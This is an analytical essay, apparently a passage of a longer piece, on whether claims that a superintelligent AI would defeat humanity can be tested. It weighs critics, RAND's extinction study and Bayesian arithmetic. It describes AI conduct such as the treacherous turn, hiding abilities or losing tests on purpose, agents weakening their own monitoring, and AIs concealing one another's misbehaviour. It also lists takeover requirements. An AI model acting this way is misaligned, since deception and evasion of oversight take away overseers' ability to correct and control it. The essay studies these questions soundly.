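Each small plan could be ordinary enough to understand without new physics, but a writer would still struggle to turn the plans into a scenario. A few of them would read as a list of minor incidents, and an account of all thousand would be too long for anyone to finish. The writer could instead say that the AI gradually gained influence over most large companies, which is easy to follow but leaves out the details a sceptic would want to check.

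## Can the claim be tested if nobody can spell it out?

Sceptics who ask for details they could check keep hearing that the real details would be too many, too strange or too hard to follow. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this makes the whole case untestable. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. They want a theory that makes predictions about earlier AIs, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that covers only future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They think the method is closer to theology than to science, and say that even belief in a flat Earth starts from something people have observed.

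Their company, Mechanize, sells services for automating work with AI and could lose business if governments acted on the book's warnings. That is a reason to read the essay carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Most of the essay is about whether an AI would turn hostile, but the charge is at least as serious for the claim that a hostile AI would win. If an AI attacks and loses, a believer can say it wasn't capable enough. If an expert finds a flaw in a scenario, the believer can say a real superintelligence would have had a better plan. If nothing happens for ten years, the believer can say the AI is waiting. The claim may also be impossible to confirm, because an AI victory might leave nobody alive to do so.

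When MIRI still had its old name, Kruel asked where the data were. A later critic argued more precisely that people whose picture of the world justifies great confidence in the ending should be able to use it to predict something surprising about the years before. The critic could not think of any major MIRI prediction in twenty years that had come true in this way. The usual answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them, but this seemed to the critic "like a cop-out".

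### Ten quiet years

Barnett and colleagues think there is already evidence against the book. Millions of people use AIs every day, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. A believer can say the AIs are only pretending to be nice. One could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

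S.K., who wrote a line-by-line rebuttal, answers that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that tried would gain nothing. Years of harmless biscuits are good evidence that the colleague is safe, because the colleague could have poisoned the office on any working day. No known AI has had a comparable opportunity, so the lack of takeover attempts is weaker evidence that AI is safe.

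Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet period should count. An observation multiplies the odds between two views by

P(observation if the first view is right) ÷ P(observation if the second is right)

Suppose believers think a hostile AI would nearly always wait, so they give each year a 98% chance of passing without an attempted takeover. Sceptics give it 100%. After ten quiet years the odds on the believers' view have changed by a factor of

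0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so somebody who began at 50% should now be at about 45%. If believers had expected an attempt every other year, the factor would have been about 0.001 and their view would be finished. They have lost little because they predicted little. The price is that they can't point to those ten years as support either.

### Taking the builders' word for it

People who can't test a claim tend to look at who is making it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complains that hardly anybody questioned the standing of Coxon and Hubinger, and that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has prepared the public to defer in this way by promoting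 a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He would challenge that myth before arguing about probabilities.

Ball is right that expertise in building AI doesn't extend to everything the claim involves. Hubinger can say with authority that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because alignment is his job, but he has no special knowledge of how armies, electricity companies or governments would cope with an attack. But Ball also says that the AI industry itself imposed the story, and his own examples count against this because they involve people who weren't selling AI. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares.

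Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, answered the September warnings with more specific claims. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the alarm is about one narrow kind of agent. Like the coding agents that millions of programmers use without trouble, it is run by an ordinary program that sends a language model its goal and situation, does whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. He thinks the danger comes from giving an agent hacking tools, removing the model's safeguards, putting few limits on what the program will carry out, and leaving it to run for days. Companies could stop doing that, he says, and lose almost no revenue.

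A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he added that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example was that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which resulted from OpenAI's experiments with agents on a hacking test.

Newport's account of the danger doesn't cover some later events, such as the OpenAI agents weakening their own monitoring after receiving routine instructions. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn supports his forecast of mayhem, but people who expect a takeover also expect mayhem first.

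The claim about missing innovations is harder to defend. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Neither achievement amounts to superintelligence. But unless Newport names something that larger language models will fail to do, he can always say the key innovations are still to come, which makes his position as hard to test as the one he is attacking.

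### The demon and the guardian angel

People could say "it would win in a way you cannot understand" about any power they imagined, including an AI that defends us. If someone tells you that a demon will destroy your town by means no human could understand, you can't refute the claim by examining the means. The same is true if a neighbour says that a guardian angel will save the town by such means.

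A decade earlier, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher examined a similar argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He compares Bostrom to philosophers who defend belief in God against the objection that terrible suffering exists. An atheist says that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably doesn't. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless to us. Bostrom likewise denies that we can conclude an AI is safe because it has behaved well in every test. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once nobody can stop it.

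Critics of sceptical theism say it implies that if you find a badly injured child in the woods, you have no reason to call an ambulance, because for all you know the suffering is necessary for some greater good. Danaher finds a milder version of this problem in Bostrom's argument. If an AI could hide its abilities, a dangerous one might already exist. In 2015 he suggested Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, as examples of systems that might be hiding theirs.

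Danaher thought readers could decide that an argument that casts suspicion on Watson is absurd, and go back to trusting careful tests. Or they could accept the argument, in which case they should be more frightened than Bostrom and want all AI research stopped at once. Danaher was sympathetic to Bostrom's concerns and didn't say that AI was safe, but he thought merely possible scenarios were given too much weight.

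The first direction looks less attractive than it did in 2015, because AIs now often recognise that they are being tested. Researchers can look for deception during testing, and the case for it no longer depends on imagining unlimited cunning. But Danaher's worry about standards of argument applies fully to claims that AI could defeat humanity, because an appeal to plans that nobody could recognise gives no reason to favour the demon over the angel.

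Either side could have plans that nobody can spell out, so there has to be a separate reason to expect one side to win. In a war between AI and humanity, as in chess, that reason would have to be a gap in ability. If the defenders have an AI as good as the attacker's, unknown plans favour neither side, and the result depends on resources, who moves first and whether attack is easier than defence. Someone who expects AI to win may reply that people couldn't tell whose side the defending AI was on, which is a better argument than appealing to unknown plans, partly because anyone can follow it.

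### How many tonnes?

Believers can answer the charge of untestability by pointing out that they only claim an AI would win if it were capable enough. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse under 40 tonnes isn't refuted when it holds under 10. The engineer's claim is still testable, because anyone can weigh the lorries before they cross.

Researchers can measure some of an AI's abilities with simulated networks, forecasting contests and persuasion experiments. If they do this before a test, a believer can't dismiss a loss just by assuming the AI wasn't capable enough. But nobody has said what level of ability would be enough, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how far an AI must outperform people. A believer who won't commit to a level can raise it after every failure.

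Barnett and colleagues unintentionally suggest a way to test whether greater ability leads to victory. They point out that there is a long range between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through this range too, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. It would also give people time to see whether more capable AIs win more often against defenders who have greater resources. A steady rise in wins would support those who think a capable enough AI would prevail, while an early plateau would support those who think the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much.

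The conditional form therefore lets us test the first half of the claim, about what AIs will be able to do, and partly test the second. But no measurement of ability can confirm the idea of a plan that we couldn't recognise.

### The fire and the dog

Another answer is that parts of the claim predict trends. One defender compared the situation to a dog sitting in a burning house. People who say the fire will kill the dog have predicted better than those who thought the fire would go out. They have made no testable predictions that differ from those of someone who also expects the fire to grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive. The defender added that this person hasn't made any testable predictions that differ from the pessimists' either.

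Bayes' rule makes the same point about AI. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a pessimist and an optimist like Buterin had each given an 80% chance that an AI would take over a hardened test network by the end of the year, while someone who thought AI was mostly hype gave 10%. AISI's results then favour the pessimist over the third person by

0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

but over the optimist by

0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1

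which means not at all. Buterin expects both attackers and defenders to get powerful AI, so news that attackers have it is no surprise to him.

The trends therefore strongly support the claim that AIs will become very capable, and the pessimists deserve credit if they said so when others didn't. *AI 2027* put dates and quantities on its trends and was followed by a public self-assessment, so it is hard to call its forecasts a matter of faith. But growing capabilities are little evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity. Testing that claim requires a case where pessimists and optimists predict different results.

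Another commenter disputed the idea that if one side's claim is untestable, the other side's is always untestable too. A theory that makes a new, risky prediction and turns out to be right deserves more credit than one that only predicts what its rivals also predict. By that standard, both pessimists and optimists could do better, since they rarely say which contests a hostile AI would win or lose next year.

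### Calling a lock weak

Another defence of the claim draws on security engineering. Engineers often call a system weak before anyone has broken into it, and a company would be foolish to wait for a working attack before fixing the weakness. On this view, it is just as foolish to demand a complete takeover plan before taking the danger from AI seriously.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that a break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because an untried attack might still work. This partly supports those who believe the claim, since nobody can demonstrate that humanity is safe from a superintelligence, however many attack plans fail.

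The rest of Herley's argument is less favourable to them. Herley shows that it is impossible to falsify a claim that a particular defence is *necessary*. Suppose a shopkeeper fits a second lock after hearing of a burglar who might be able to open the first. Ten years without a burglary won't show that the second lock was unnecessary. Herley concludes in the paper's abstract that new information can only "ratchet upward" the list of precautions, since even speculation about an attacker can add to it. A security engineer who took every imaginable attacker seriously would therefore never finish adding precautions.

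Engineers have seen many similar locks fail, so they know from experience which warnings to act on. Nobody has comparable experience of conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. The comparison with security therefore supports the modest claim that people shouldn't assume they are safe, but not the stronger claim that they would lose.

The modest claim may be enough to justify precautions. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with them that a credible prediction needs a theory backed by evidence. It still takes the risk seriously, because an immature field can be expected to contain very different arguments, but it is wary of giving doom a high probability. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects classing some dangers as "speculative risk" and then giving them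 less priority. Both positions are reasonable. A claim that is hard to check may well be true, but the difficulty is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of it.

### RAND looks for a counterexample

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to test the claim with something more like an experiment than a story. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", which a single conclusive scenario would refute. Vermeer, who proposed the project, says they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

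They then examined nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change as possible routes. For each, they asked what physical effect would be needed and whether an AI could bring it about. This avoids guessing what a superintelligence would think. For example, however clever an AI is, it can't detonate more warheads than exist unless it first gets somebody to build more.

The general finding was that extinction would be very hard to bring about, because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. Vermeer's arithmetic illustrates the problem for the attacker. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave

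8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or through deliberate changes to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident.

So the hypothesis survived only in a weak sense. Its survival depends heavily on the word "conclusively", because a scenario that is possible but very difficult doesn't clearly refute it. Vermeer's own summary is that it would not be absurd to say AI could kill everyone.

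Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study, published the following year, that reaches a different conclusion about one route. The study counts nuclear war and malicious use of AI among this century's extinction threats, though it rates both as unlikely. Malicious use suggests a human attacker, so the study is less relevant to an AI takeover.

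In a reply to RAND titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three routes to extinction that humans had listed. A reader answered that the obvious first step would be to name a fourth. Nobody in the exchange described one in any detail.

The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it liked over anything else. This is a sound criticism of using RAND's result to dismiss takeover, since the study examined killing everyone, which is much harder. But Rotterdam is a poor model for what an AI could do. The Germans had already invaded with an army, needed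 soldiers and officials to hold the country, and lost it after five years.

The most useful part of the study for anyone watching AI develop is a list of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to adopt that aim, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and keep going without people to maintain it. RAND concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

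An AI seeking only control could do without the last item on the list. The list is also incomplete if the opponent fights back. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods and at resisting attempts to shut it down.

### What would count as evidence

An observation is useful if people who expect AI to win and people who expect it to lose would make different predictions about it. Another quiet year, resignation or gripping story would be very weak evidence for either side. The results below would be stronger evidence, provided that the researchers ran their tests in closed settings and with volunteers.

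| What to watch | Should raise confidence that AI would win | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on test networks that people and an equally good AI are defending | The attacker usually succeeds | The defenders usually find it and remove it |
| What happens after a successful attack | The agent keeps control when the owners try to take the network back | The owners recover it quickly |
| Persuading people to break rules that matter to them | Trained staff often comply, and go on complying for weeks | Few comply, or they soon report it |
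| AIs from different developers working together | They conceal one another's misbehaviour | They report it |
| Finding agents that misbehave | Discovery still takes months | Discovery takes hours, even when agents try to hide |
| Power stations and chip factories | Robots can run and repair them with almost no people | They still need many skilled workers |

The last row may change faster than the others. According to another RAND paper, once millions of robots are in use, they could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A robot that works well under human supervision might still fail without it, so the number of factories that can run for months without a person inside is a better sign than the number of robots sold.

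None of these results would settle the matter alone, but several together could move a reasonable person a long way. Suppose a pessimist gives the attacker an 80% chance in a defended test, and an optimist gives it 20%. A win for the attacker multiplies the odds on the pessimist's view by four, and a loss divides them by four. Somebody who began by giving that view a 10% chance would, after three wins, have odds of

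(1 ÷ 9) × 4³ ≈ 7.1

or about 88%. After three losses they would be at about 0.2%. Both figures assume that the tests are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same AI attacked similar networks each time.

An AI might also lose on purpose. If the pessimist thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI able to win would lose deliberately, the predicted chance of a win falls from 80% to 56%. A win then multiplies the odds by 2.8, and a loss multiplies them by 0.55 instead of 0.25. Losses would still count against the pessimist, but only if the pessimist had named the 30% before the test, because someone who chose the figure afterwards could use it to explain away any result.
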